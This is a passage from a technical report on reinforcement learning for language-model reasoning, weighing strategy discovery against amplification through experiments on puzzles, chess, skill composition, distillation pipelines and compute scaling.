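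*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) also divides training into two stages to explain why some studies find that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve while others find that it widens it. Early training exploits what already works and may narrow the range, while prolonged training explores and can widen it. According to Hu and colleagues' summary of the theory, the model at first mostly samples tokens that already earn high rewards, so their probabilities rise while the probability of the best token stays flat. The model samples the best token often enough to learn from it only when the probabilities of the high-reward tokens have little room left to rise.

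A late rise of this kind doesn't necessarily mean the strategy was discovered late. In the earlier three-action example, the probability of the best action also fell at first, even though that calculation involved no sampling. In a real run, a strategy could appear in the first few steps and stay rare for a long time because others were improving faster.

The two-stage results are harder to reconcile with RELEX. If the most useful strategies developed only late in training, the first 75 steps should not have been enough to predict the final accuracy. Both stages may have begun by then, since the execution stage can be very short in capable Qwen models. The AIME results from AlphaRL fit this explanation, because predictions from 10% of training failed in all three runs, while those from 40% succeeded with DAPO and partly with GRPO. The direction of later progress seems to have formed between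 those two points.

In these runs, strategic habits could keep spreading for most of training even though the model had sampled them near the beginning, which fits amplification better than discovery. But all the runs started with models that solved many of their training problems and earned rewards from the first steps. When rewards stay near zero for a long time before accuracy rises, RELEX and AlphaRL have little to extrapolate from in the early weights.

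## Problems the starting model almost never solves

The runs that RELEX and AlphaRL extrapolated earned rewards from the first steps, but a run on harder problems can go a long time without any. If each step draws 64 of 17,000 training problems and samples 16 rollouts for each, a model that solves a particular problem once in 1,000 attempts will take about 16,600 steps on average to solve it for the first time. That is longer than R1-Zero's whole run. A strategy that works once in 1,000 attempts on every problem would usually appear within the first few steps, because each step includes 1,024 rollouts.

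### A long plateau and a sudden rise

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied hard problems separately, because a run on a large mixed dataset seldom samples any one of them often enough to learn from it. Sun and colleagues built families of programming problems, where the problems in each family need much the same method. Some families are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining.

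In the family they examined most closely, the factory has to accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion weights, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. They trained it with GRPO, using 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, and compared three ways of giving reward:

- **Pass or fail.** Rewarding only factories that passed every test produced no progress, because no rollout earned the reward.
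- **Partial credit.** Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, then progress stopped with fewer than 0.01% of the factories fully correct.
- **Partial credit, then pass or fail.** After the switch, the share of fully correct factories stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly until the model could solve the whole family.

Sun and colleagues call the abrupt rise "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after long training. They describe the 450 steps as exploration and the rise as the moment the model discovers the key strategy.

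The first result is good evidence that discovery can be the bottleneck. With a pass-or-fail reward alone, the run had no successes to reinforce, and more compute of the same kind might never have helped. The plateau in the third run is harder to interpret, because its success rate was low but not zero. The plateau's 450 steps contained about 346,000 rollouts, so a success rate of only 0.1% would have produced about 350 correct factories before the rise.

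Slow amplification also produces a long plateau in accuracy followed by a sudden rise. In the earlier two-strategy example, the rewarded strategy typically appears in the first step or two, but with exact policy gradient its probability stays below 1% for about 90% of the time it takes to reach one half. Someone looking only at accuracy might think the model discovered the strategy much later than it did.

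Two other experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that part of the plateau was amplification of solutions the model had already found. In one, they saved the model's successful solutions and added up to three of them to the rollouts when the same problem came up again. The sharp rise in accuracy came earlier, but accuracy improved more slowly after it. Saved solutions can only help once the model has produced some, so part of the original plateau must have come after the first successes.

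The other experiment used programs that simulate bouncing balls. The same model could already solve some of the basic problems, so Sun and colleagues used a pass-or-fail reward from the beginning. Success on the training problems still stayed near zero for about the first two thirds of the run (200 of 300 steps), then jumped to 70%. The model's early successes may have relied on a cruder method that worked only in simple cases, and without strategy labels we can't tell when the general method first appeared.

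Partial credit didn't always get training started. In a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests passed rose slightly and levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct factory. Training on some related puzzles could replace partial credit. The model nearly mastered the original family after practising on puzzles about matching colour patterns, but not after practising on equally difficult puzzles that treat the colours as binary digits. Difficulty alone was therefore a poor guide to which puzzles would help the model find the missing strategy.

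### What reinforcement learning changed in chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study individual decisions. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict moves in human games from a 54-billion-token collection. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles with worked reasoning, written entirely as possible sequences of moves. After that, they applied reinforcement learning with eight rollouts per puzzle. A rollout received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

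Chess has few legal moves in any position, so Shen and colleagues could measure the probability of each one, averaged over 128 samples of the model's reasoning. They did this for a model with 50 million weights at several points in 750 steps of reinforcement learning, on test puzzles at five levels of difficulty. They sorted the main changes into three categories:

| Category | Before reinforcement learning | After |
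|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth amplification | The correct move is among the top three | It stays there and gains probability |
| Tail discovery | The correct move is outside the top three, with a probability below 5% | It is among the top three |
| Wrong-mode amplification | The correct move is outside the top three, and a wrong move ranks first | The correct move is still outside, and the wrong move gains probability |

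On easy puzzles, most changes were ground-truth amplification. Tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification became more common as the puzzles got harder. On one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning gradually raised the correct move to first place, though a different wrong move kept a substantial share.

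Reinforcement learning changed which moves the fine-tuned model preferred in ways that depended on the position. Shen and colleagues also tested whether sharpening alone could explain the trained model's preferences. They raised all the fine-tuned model's move probabilities to the same power and rescaled them, but the best single power closed only 17% of the gap between the two models.

This is evidence against the strong claim that reinforcement learning only makes first choices more reliable. However, "tail discovery" includes much that this report defines as amplification. A move with a probability of 4% appears about once in 25 rollouts, and at least once in 28% of groups of eight. A puzzle that needs several such moves can take many more attempts, about 15,600 for three moves.

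The test puzzles also shared no positions with the training puzzles. The model never received a reward on them, so the moves that became likely, correct or wrong, must have done so because of what it learned on other puzzles. These categories therefore describe how training generalised, and they don't show how many rollouts the run needed before its first success on any puzzle.

With training, the model considered more candidate moves and chose better among them, but the longest line it examined stayed about the same length. Even after 1,000 steps, few rollouts contained the correct line to a depth of four. Finding a good first move seems to have been much easier to learn than planning a long sequence.

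### How pretraining reduces the compute needed for discovery

Pretraining can raise a model's chance of solving a problem before reinforcement learning begins. If longer pretraining raises the success rate on each puzzle in a set from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the first success on each takes 100 rollouts on average instead of 10,000. This reduction applies to every puzzle in the set, whereas a rollout on one puzzle may not help the model solve the others.

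To find out when this is worthwhile, Shen and colleagues combined different amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning in 36 runs, using models with 20 to 680 million weights. For the smallest model, reinforcement learning's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. When they fitted a formula to the results and used it to optimize model size as well, the best share rose from about 20% to 28% over the range they covered.

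When compute was limited, making the starting model stronger worked better than sampling more from a weak one. As the gains from pretraining shrank, it became worth using a larger share of the compute for reinforcement learning. These shares are in FLOPs. Reinforcement learning's share of GPU hours would probably be higher, because generating rollouts uses hardware less efficiently than pretraining does.

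Shen and colleagues describe the accuracy of each run as

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

where $C$ is the compute for reinforcement learning, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount and $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy at that amount. Each tenfold increase in compute adds $B$ to the accuracy. A lower pretraining loss, which means better predictions of human moves, went with a higher $R_{\text{ref}}$ almost without exception. More pretraining data also went with a larger $B$. For models of the same size, ten times as many tokens raised $B$ by somewhat less than 2 percentage points on puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

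A smaller experiment on mathematics showed a similar pattern. Shen and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached higher accuracy and improved faster.

A run from a strong base model can therefore appear to need little discovery partly because the model's developer has already used compute on pretraining. Comparisons involving distillation similarly understate compute when they leave out the teacher's training. But faster progress after longer pretraining doesn't show that discovery was the slow part. In the two-strategy example, a higher starting probability shortens both the wait for the first success and the amplification by the same proportion.

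The benefit also depended on how Shen and colleagues measured accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly, while more pretraining often raised it. This fits the results on individual moves, because amplifying wrong moves on some puzzles can cancel out new successes on others. Chess is much simpler than language, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens and a single accepted solution to each puzzle, so the best shares for language models may be quite different.

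### New combinations of skills the model already has

A model can know every step of a solution and still never put the steps together. Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can teach models to do so. As Qu describes the experiment, the models first learned individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, but never saw $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught them to combine the functions, and they could apply this skill in new settings. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than raise the probability of solutions the models already used often.

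Other experiments disagree about how far this goes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no improvement unless fine-tuning had already included short combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but in almost all cases still failed on problems that required two of them together. By contrast, Sun and colleagues trained a model on separate features of the bouncing-ball problem, such as a moving box and gravity, and it then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them. They suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can join pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning. The model stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the ball's path repeats exactly.

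Qu proposes to explain such disagreements by measuring how often the starting model produces a complete correct solution and how reliably it carries out each step when told which step to do. If both are high, reinforcement learning only has to amplify solutions the model already produces. If the model can do each step but almost never completes a solution, it needs to combine the steps in a new way. If it can't do one of the steps, it may need further teaching before reinforcement learning can work.

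In Qu's experiments with five-digit strings, three models had learned to rotate a string but not to add three to its first digit. After reinforcement learning, all three still solved no problems, even when they had first seen 100 worked examples that mixed the two operations. With 300 examples, each model began to solve a few problems, and reinforcement learning could then improve its performance.

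| Model, after 300 mixed examples | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3% | 17.2% | 3.3% | 37.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.1% | 23.4% | 2.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5% | 39.9% | 9.3% | 55.1% |

Pass@64 rose steeply, so these runs did more than improve reliability on problems the models could already solve within 64 attempts. Results also differed sharply between 100 and 300 examples. Training worked when the starting success rate was 0.1% to 0.5%, but not when it was too low to observe.

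The experiments support Qu's claim that reinforcement learning depends on whether the model ever samples a complete solution during training, even if it has mastered each step. They don't show that testing the steps separately helps predict the outcome. The models in the table still failed almost every time when asked only to add three to the first digit, yet they did it correctly within some complete solutions, so a prediction based on the separate test would have been too pessimistic. Qu also leaves open where the boundaries between the three cases lie, and whether the approach works on natural problems, where people can divide one solution into steps in many ways.

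Developers may be able to make combinations easier to reach by changing the training data. *Composition-RL* (2026) chains pairs of problems so that the model must solve one before starting the other. On chains of three, which were longer than any in training, a 4-billion-weight model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for the combinations.

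The structure of a solution affects how soon a model learns it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a task where a model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped with longer problems and with solution structures the model had not seen in training. Models mastered solutions that divide the work evenly into shallow parts before those that require one long chain. A model can go wrong at more places in a long chain, so it will usually sample complete ones less often.

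### Hints and partial solutions

A developer can test for a discovery bottleneck by giving the model help and measuring how much compute this saves. But the help may speed up amplification as well as discovery.

Starting training from partial solutions can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to get a first success. Suppose a solution depends on four decisions, and the model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts. If it is given a text in which the first three decisions are already right, it succeeds once in 10 attempts. Once it makes the last decision reliably, the developer can remove the third decision from the supplied text, then the second, then the first. The first successes at these four stages take about 40 attempts in total, instead of 10,000.

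Supplying partial solutions also shortens amplification. With exact policy gradient, as in the two-strategy example, raising a strategy from 10% to one half takes about 13 units of time, so four such stages take about 53. Starting from 1 in 10,000 takes about 10,000 units. In this idealised case, partial solutions therefore save more than 99% of both kinds of compute, so we could not infer from a large saving which kind had been the bottleneck. The calculation assumes that the model can use what it learned from the supplied text when it has to write that part itself.

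*Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing methods that use partial solutions. UFT gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution and gradually shortens it. BREAD starts new rollouts from intermediate points in an expert's solution. Qu suggests a related test before training, which gives the model longer and longer parts of a correct solution and measures how often it can finish. A sharp rise after one step would suggest that the model can do the rest but rarely finds that step.

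Shi and colleagues' own method gives the model a strategy without calculations or answers. They used solutions from DeepSeek-R1 to write short descriptions of the type of problem, the approach and the general steps. For each problem, the model made eight attempts without the description and four with it. GRPO trained the model on the eight unaided attempts. A second loss moved the model's token probabilities without the description closer to its probabilities with the description. This loss had more weight on problems where the description made success much more likely.

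The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The last three methods used the same initial fine-tuning and the same number of rollouts.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with complete expert solutions (LUFFY) | GRPO with strategy descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.2 | 26.9 | 28.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.2 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 52.1 |
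| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.4 | 25.2 | 26.5 | 27.6 |

Adding descriptions of a stronger model's strategies to ordinary GRPO raised scores by 2.2 to 3.0 points. If finding the right approach had been the main obstacle, we might expect a larger gain. The initial fine-tuning on R1's solutions may already have taught the model many of these strategies, leaving less for the descriptions to add.

Compared with GRPO alone, adding the descriptions helped the 1.5B model more than the 7B model. Shi and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit more, but they measure improvement over each model's starting score (9.9 points for the 7B model and 6.7 for the 1.5B model), which does not isolate the effect of the descriptions. The smaller model's larger gain over GRPO fits the idea that weaker models have more trouble finding a good approach, but the evidence is slim because the difference is less than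 a point.

They also trained the 7B model only to match how it behaved when given the descriptions, without GRPO on its unaided attempts. Learning from a known strategy raised the reward quickly at first, but the final average was 48.6, below the 49.9 of GRPO alone. The model still needed practice on its own attempts to reach the best result.

### Teachers that see the answer

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) avoids the search for answers by giving the teacher, a model with 7 billion weights, each problem together with its solution. The teacher writes an explanation that connects the two, and earns a higher reward when the explanation makes the solution more probable to a student model. It also receives a penalty for steps to which the student, given only the problem, assigns very low probability, because otherwise it could earn a high reward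 by repeating the solution.

Each explanation still receives a single score, so the method does not identify which tokens made it useful. But the score can take intermediate values, so GRPO can rank the explanations in a group even if none of them is good. Training took 125 steps of 1,024 explanations each, or 128,000 in total. The researchers then fine-tuned students on the teacher's explanations for about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems.

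| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on its own attempts | 40.8 |
| Fine-tuning on edited texts from DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the 7B teacher's explanations | 49.5 |

On AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a set of graduate-level science questions, a small teacher that saw the answers was more useful than a far larger one that had to find them. The comparison with direct reinforcement learning is less clear, because that run used different training problems and the table compares accuracy, not compute.

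Most of the benefit did not depend on training the teacher by reinforcement learning. Before that training, Cetin and colleagues showed the teacher the answer to each problem, had it write 16 explanations, and kept the one with the highest reward. Students trained on these texts achieved 90% of the improvement that R1's texts gave. However, the teacher had already trained briefly on a public dataset of R1's reasoning, so it started with a way of working that R1's developers had spent the compute to discover.

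Cetin and colleagues also used Countdown, a task absent from the original training problems. Direct reinforcement learning on Countdown reached 50.8%, barely more than the 49.2% of students distilled only on the original problems. The problems it solved overlapped by more than 98.5% with those solved by a student trained on R1's texts. New students trained on the teacher's explanations of Countdown solutions did better than direct reinforcement learning, even though the teacher had no further training. Supplying answers seems to have taught something here that the model's own search did not find.

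### How many rollouts to spend on each problem

Developers can also change the number of rollouts per problem without giving the model any help. This affects discovery and amplification differently. Suppose a strategy works on every training problem, appears in 0.1% of rollouts and always earns reward. Suppose also that each step contains 1,024 rollouts, which the developer divides among problems.

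| Rollouts per problem | Problems per step | Groups with at least one success | Advantage of a lone success | Time to one half with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 1.6% | 3.9 | about 270 |
| 64 | 16 | 6.2% | 7.9 | about 140 |
| 256 | 4 | 22.6% | 16.0 | about 90 |

The last column uses the same assumptions as the two-strategy example. Larger groups cut amplification by up to two thirds, because GRPO gives a rare success more weight when it is compared with more failures. The first success takes 1,000 rollouts on average in every row. If larger groups greatly speed up a real run, the saving may therefore come from using successes better rather than finding them sooner.

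Groups of 256 rollouts are wasteful for problems the model already solves half the time. A group of four contains both a success and a failure 87.5% of the time, which gives GRPO a training signal. Moving rollouts from easy problems to hard ones can speed up discovery. If the model always solves 60% of the problems and the developer drops them, each remaining problem can receive 2.5 times as many rollouts for the same compute. The average wait for a first success then falls by 60%. A problem with a success rate of one in a million would still need about a million rollouts, however.

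## What large developers' training runs show

Most of the experiments so far used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and many stopped after a few hundred steps. A longer run gives rare strategies more chances to appear, so the balance between discovery and amplification could differ in the runs that produce commercial models. Developers publish little about those runs, and the most detailed public evidence on long training comes from researchers at Meta and several universities.

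### A run of 100,000 GPU hours

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU hours to test whether the early part of a training run predicts the rest. Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps and took 100,000 GPU hours. Another run took 50,000 GPU hours to train Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token.

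They measured progress by the average pass rate on 1,000 problems that they kept out of the training set, and described it with the formula

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. The ceiling $A$ is the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

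For the 8-billion-weight model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU hours closely predicted the next 50,000. The fit gave $A$ = 0.645 and $B$ = 1.70. With that value of $B$, a run reaches 90% of its possible gain at about 3.6 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at about 15 times. A run that reached 99% would therefore use about 7% of its compute on the first half of the gain and three quarters on going from 90% to 99%.

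### What the ceiling and speed could mean

Comparing a run's ceiling with its speed does not cleanly separate discovery from amplification. A run that never finds a working strategy for some problems will have a low ceiling, and one that is slow to reinforce what it finds will have a large $C_{\text{mid}}$, but a low ceiling can also have another cause. A pass rate of 64.5% could mean that the model always solves 645 of the 1,000 problems and never solves the others, which would suggest missing strategies. It could also mean that the model solves every problem 64.5% of the time, which would suggest that it has the strategies but uses them unreliably.

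Khatri and colleagues also found that changes unrelated to strategies can move the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because small numerical differences between the generating and training software had been distorting the updates. A schedule that left GPUs idle less often made the run faster, so it needed less compute, measured here in GPU hours, even though what the model had to learn was unchanged.

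Raising the limit on rollout length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. This gain is closer to discovery than to transfer, because a strategy that needs 20,000 tokens can't earn a reward under the shorter limit. Excluding problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time also raised the ceiling. That fits the earlier finding by Chen, Zheng and colleagues that long runs can waste updates on problems the model has mastered.

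Changing the number of rollouts per problem between 8 and 32, while keeping the total number of rollouts fixed, made almost no difference. Larger groups sped up amplification in the two-strategy example, but Khatri and colleagues' final recipe scales advantages across the whole batch, which largely removes that effect. We also would not expect the wait for a generally useful strategy to change, because the total stayed the same. The result is compatible with either explanation.

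The smoothness of the curve is more informative. If the run had found one powerful strategy after 50,000 GPU hours, the pass rate should have risen above the prediction. Many small discoveries at different times could still average out to a smooth curve, but they would have to be habits that carry over between problems, because the model never trained on the 1,000 test problems.

The starting model also had less to discover than a base model would. Khatri and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on about 32 billion tokens of reasoning texts, counting repeated passes, so it had already learned to reason at length by transfer. In most of the runs, the pass rate rose quickly during roughly the first 1,500 GPU hours, which the researchers left out of their main fits. Those hours equal 1.5% of the compute in the longest run. If the model found the most useful strategies similarly early in that run,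 nearly all of the run's compute came afterwards.

Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, an earlier project with about 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, as having uncovered strategies beyond its base model's abilities. Their own curves track pass rates, which can't show whether runs more than three times as long also uncovered such strategies.

### Ord's estimate and Epoch AI's reply

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord uses charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3 to compare the effects of compute for reinforcement learning and inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer questions. On the o1 chart, 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

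The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for inference, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that compute for reinforcement learning has to grow about 10,000-fold, a round number, to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Extending the o1 line from a 33-point gain to a 60-point gain gives about 4,300-fold. On a later chart that covers o1 and o3, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400-fold for 60 points.

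Ord argues that such increases were feasible only because reinforcement learning began with so little compute. In his example, raising reinforcement learning compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

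He also attributes most of the gain from reasoning models to longer answers. Training improved accuracy somewhat at a fixed length, but it also let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. If these runs mainly taught models to use longer answers, training may have consisted of finding one broad habit and then practicing it extensively to make it reliable. OpenAI's charts contain no information about strategies, so this is only a possible reading.

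In its February 2026 reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, the research organisation Epoch AI agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer reasoning, but is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure. Ord had to read the slopes from a few points on charts without absolute compute figures, and better algorithms can change those slopes. Epoch AI notes that Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO on comparable tests, though at much lower compute than o1 and o3. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's figure from 10,000-fold to 100-fold.

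Under Khatri and colleagues' formula, with $B$ = 1.70, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only about five times as much compute. This isn't directly comparable with Ord's figure, because it measures progress towards the ceiling of a single recipe on problems like those in training. Still, the difference is large enough to make a universal exchange rate between the two kinds of compute unlikely.

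Epoch AI also disputes that high inference costs will last. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell roughly threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, partly because of distillation. It cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and may do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the true cost could be falling more slowly.

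### Why diminishing returns fit either explanation

Amplification alone can produce diminishing returns. In the two-strategy example, exact policy gradient takes about 13 units of time to raise the rewarded strategy from one half to 90%, 108 to reach 99%, and 1,013 to reach 99.9%. The model has nothing left to discover, but progress slows because it learns from the difference between successes and failures, and failures become rare. The failure rate then falls roughly as one over the training time. Khatri and colleagues' formula gives the same pattern at high compute if the ceiling and $B$ are both 1.

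Discovery can produce the same kind of slowdown. Suppose the number of problems that need 100 to 1,000 rollouts for a first success equals the number that need 1,000 to 10,000, and so on for each further factor of ten. Each tenfold increase in rollouts then makes the same number of additional problems solvable. Accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as on OpenAI's charts, even if the model masters every problem immediately after its first success.

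Longer answers can also flatten the line. If the average rollout grows in proportion to the number of steps, ten times as many steps require about 100 times as much compute. Ord links the poor returns to the small amount of information in each reward. This would flatten the line only if the information per FLOP kept falling during training, as it does when answers get longer but still earn one reward each. A constant disadvantage per FLOP would only shift the line sideways.

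### Training specialists and combining them

The curves can't settle the question, but how developers arrange their training may help. Several now use reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each domain, then distil the specialists into one model. In the pipeline Xiaomi describes in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), each specialist learns from rewards suited to its domain, and a single student then learns from all the specialists by on-policy distillation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as other examples of this general approach.

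*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation entirely replaced the stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks used to train the previous model, V3.2. DeepSeek first trains each specialist model by fine-tuning and GRPO, then has one student model learn from more than ten of them. At each position, it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Scoring only the token the student wrote would take less memory and compute, but DeepSeek found that this made the updates noisy and often made training unstable.

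The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process with twelve specialists. The system sends each problem to one teacher, and the student learns by on-policy distillation alone, without rewards. The twelve teachers have 250 billion weights each and don't all fit on the GPUs at once, so the system keeps one there and swaps in the others from ordinary memory as needed.

The spread of these pipelines suggests that developers find transferring a skill takes less compute than learning it by reinforcement learning. If it took as much, the pipelines would double the compute needed for each skill. But saving compute may not be the main reason developers use them. DeepSeek says distillation avoids the loss of performance that often occurs when developers merge weights or train on mixed tasks. Training separate specialists also lets a developer choose different rewards and answer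 lengths for different purposes.

Mixed training doesn't always cause such problems. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and coding together, and it improved smoothly in both, although they call this result preliminary and used only two domains.

Developers also distil large models into smaller ones. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Helen Toner (2026) described the practice as routine among major AI companies and gave Google's Gemini Flash models as an example. She named one benefit, that small models are cheaper to run. The Qwen team's comparison is more direct evidence that distilling a small model can take fewer GPU-hours than training it by reinforcement learning.

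None of these choices measures discovery, because distilling a specialist also avoids repeating its amplification.

### Merging successive runs

DeepSeek extended this approach in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, released in September 2026. It kept the usual order of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, but increased the number of teachers to more than 40. The best teacher for a domain could come from an earlier stage of development and have a different architecture from the student, so the final model could use the results of older runs without repeating them.

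During the reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek also combined the weights of checkpoints from separate runs and used the merged model to start the next run. The runs differed in their settings or scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. DeepSeek reports that merging further improved accuracy and reduced the number of tokens the model needed.

Merging needs no new rollouts or teacher scores to transfer what several runs have learned. It may work here partly because reinforcement learning tends to make small, regular changes to the weights, as Cai and colleagues found in much smaller models. Further training after each merge can also repair some of the damage from merging. The gains could be new strategies from different runs or more reliable use of the same strategies.

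DeepSeek found that accuracy on coding tasks kept improving with more reinforcement learning steps. Because it made no major change to the training algorithm, it attributes essentially all of the model's post-training gains to better and more varied tasks. Automated agents built the coding tasks, several other agents attempted each one, and another adjusted tests that were too easy or too difficult. This selection reduces the need for long searches by removing some tasks on which the model would almost never earn a reward. A run on the remaining tasks may need little discovery partly because the developer has already used compute to choose them.

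### The compute that developers report

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* does not break down its compute between reinforcement learning and distillation. The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 5,000 GPU hours for all training after pretraining and context extension, or 0.2% of the model's total of 2.788 million. That stage included distilling reasoning from R1-series models. By comparison, reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

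R1-Zero's reinforcement learning thus took 20 times as many GPU hours as all of V3's final stage. This ratio doesn't measure how much compute distillation saved, because V3 was a general chat model and did not match the R1 models in reasoning. The 5,000 GPU hours for the final stage also exclude the training of V3's teachers.

Combining specialists can take far more compute than simple fine-tuning. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compares the two for a Qwen3 student with 8 billion weights:

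| Set of specialists | On-policy distillation | Fine-tuning on teachers' texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIA | 383 GPU hours | 26 GPU hours | 14.8 |
| Agent×3 | 416 GPU hours | 18 GPU hours | 23.1 |

The student's own rollouts took 86.5% to 96.0% of the time in each distillation step. The comparison leaves out the compute used to generate the teachers' texts, which a developer can reuse in many runs.

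These ratios seem to contradict Thinking Machines Lab's estimate that on-policy distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute than fine-tuning on a teacher's texts, but the two measure different things. The lab compared the FLOPs needed for the same ten-point gain, while the new figures are the GPU hours each method used for its full planned training. A developer might still prefer on-policy distillation, even if it takes more compute, because the student keeps more of what it could already do. So we can't assume that developers always choose the form of transfer that uses the least compute.

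### The economics of copying

Copying a capability can take far less compute than developing it. In the back-distillation experiment, the copy took only 1% to 2% of the compute used for the teacher's reinforcement learning. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, argues that a capability tends to become cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures to stop rivals from training on a developer's model outputs are unlikely to remove the incentive to copy by themselves, even if they raise the cost or reduce the quality of the copies, and that broader policy tools might be needed. A rival may still save less by copying than the original developer would, because it has to pay for the teacher's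 answers and often sees only the finished text. Without the teacher's token probabilities, it can't use the form of on-policy distillation that produced the 1% to 2% figure.
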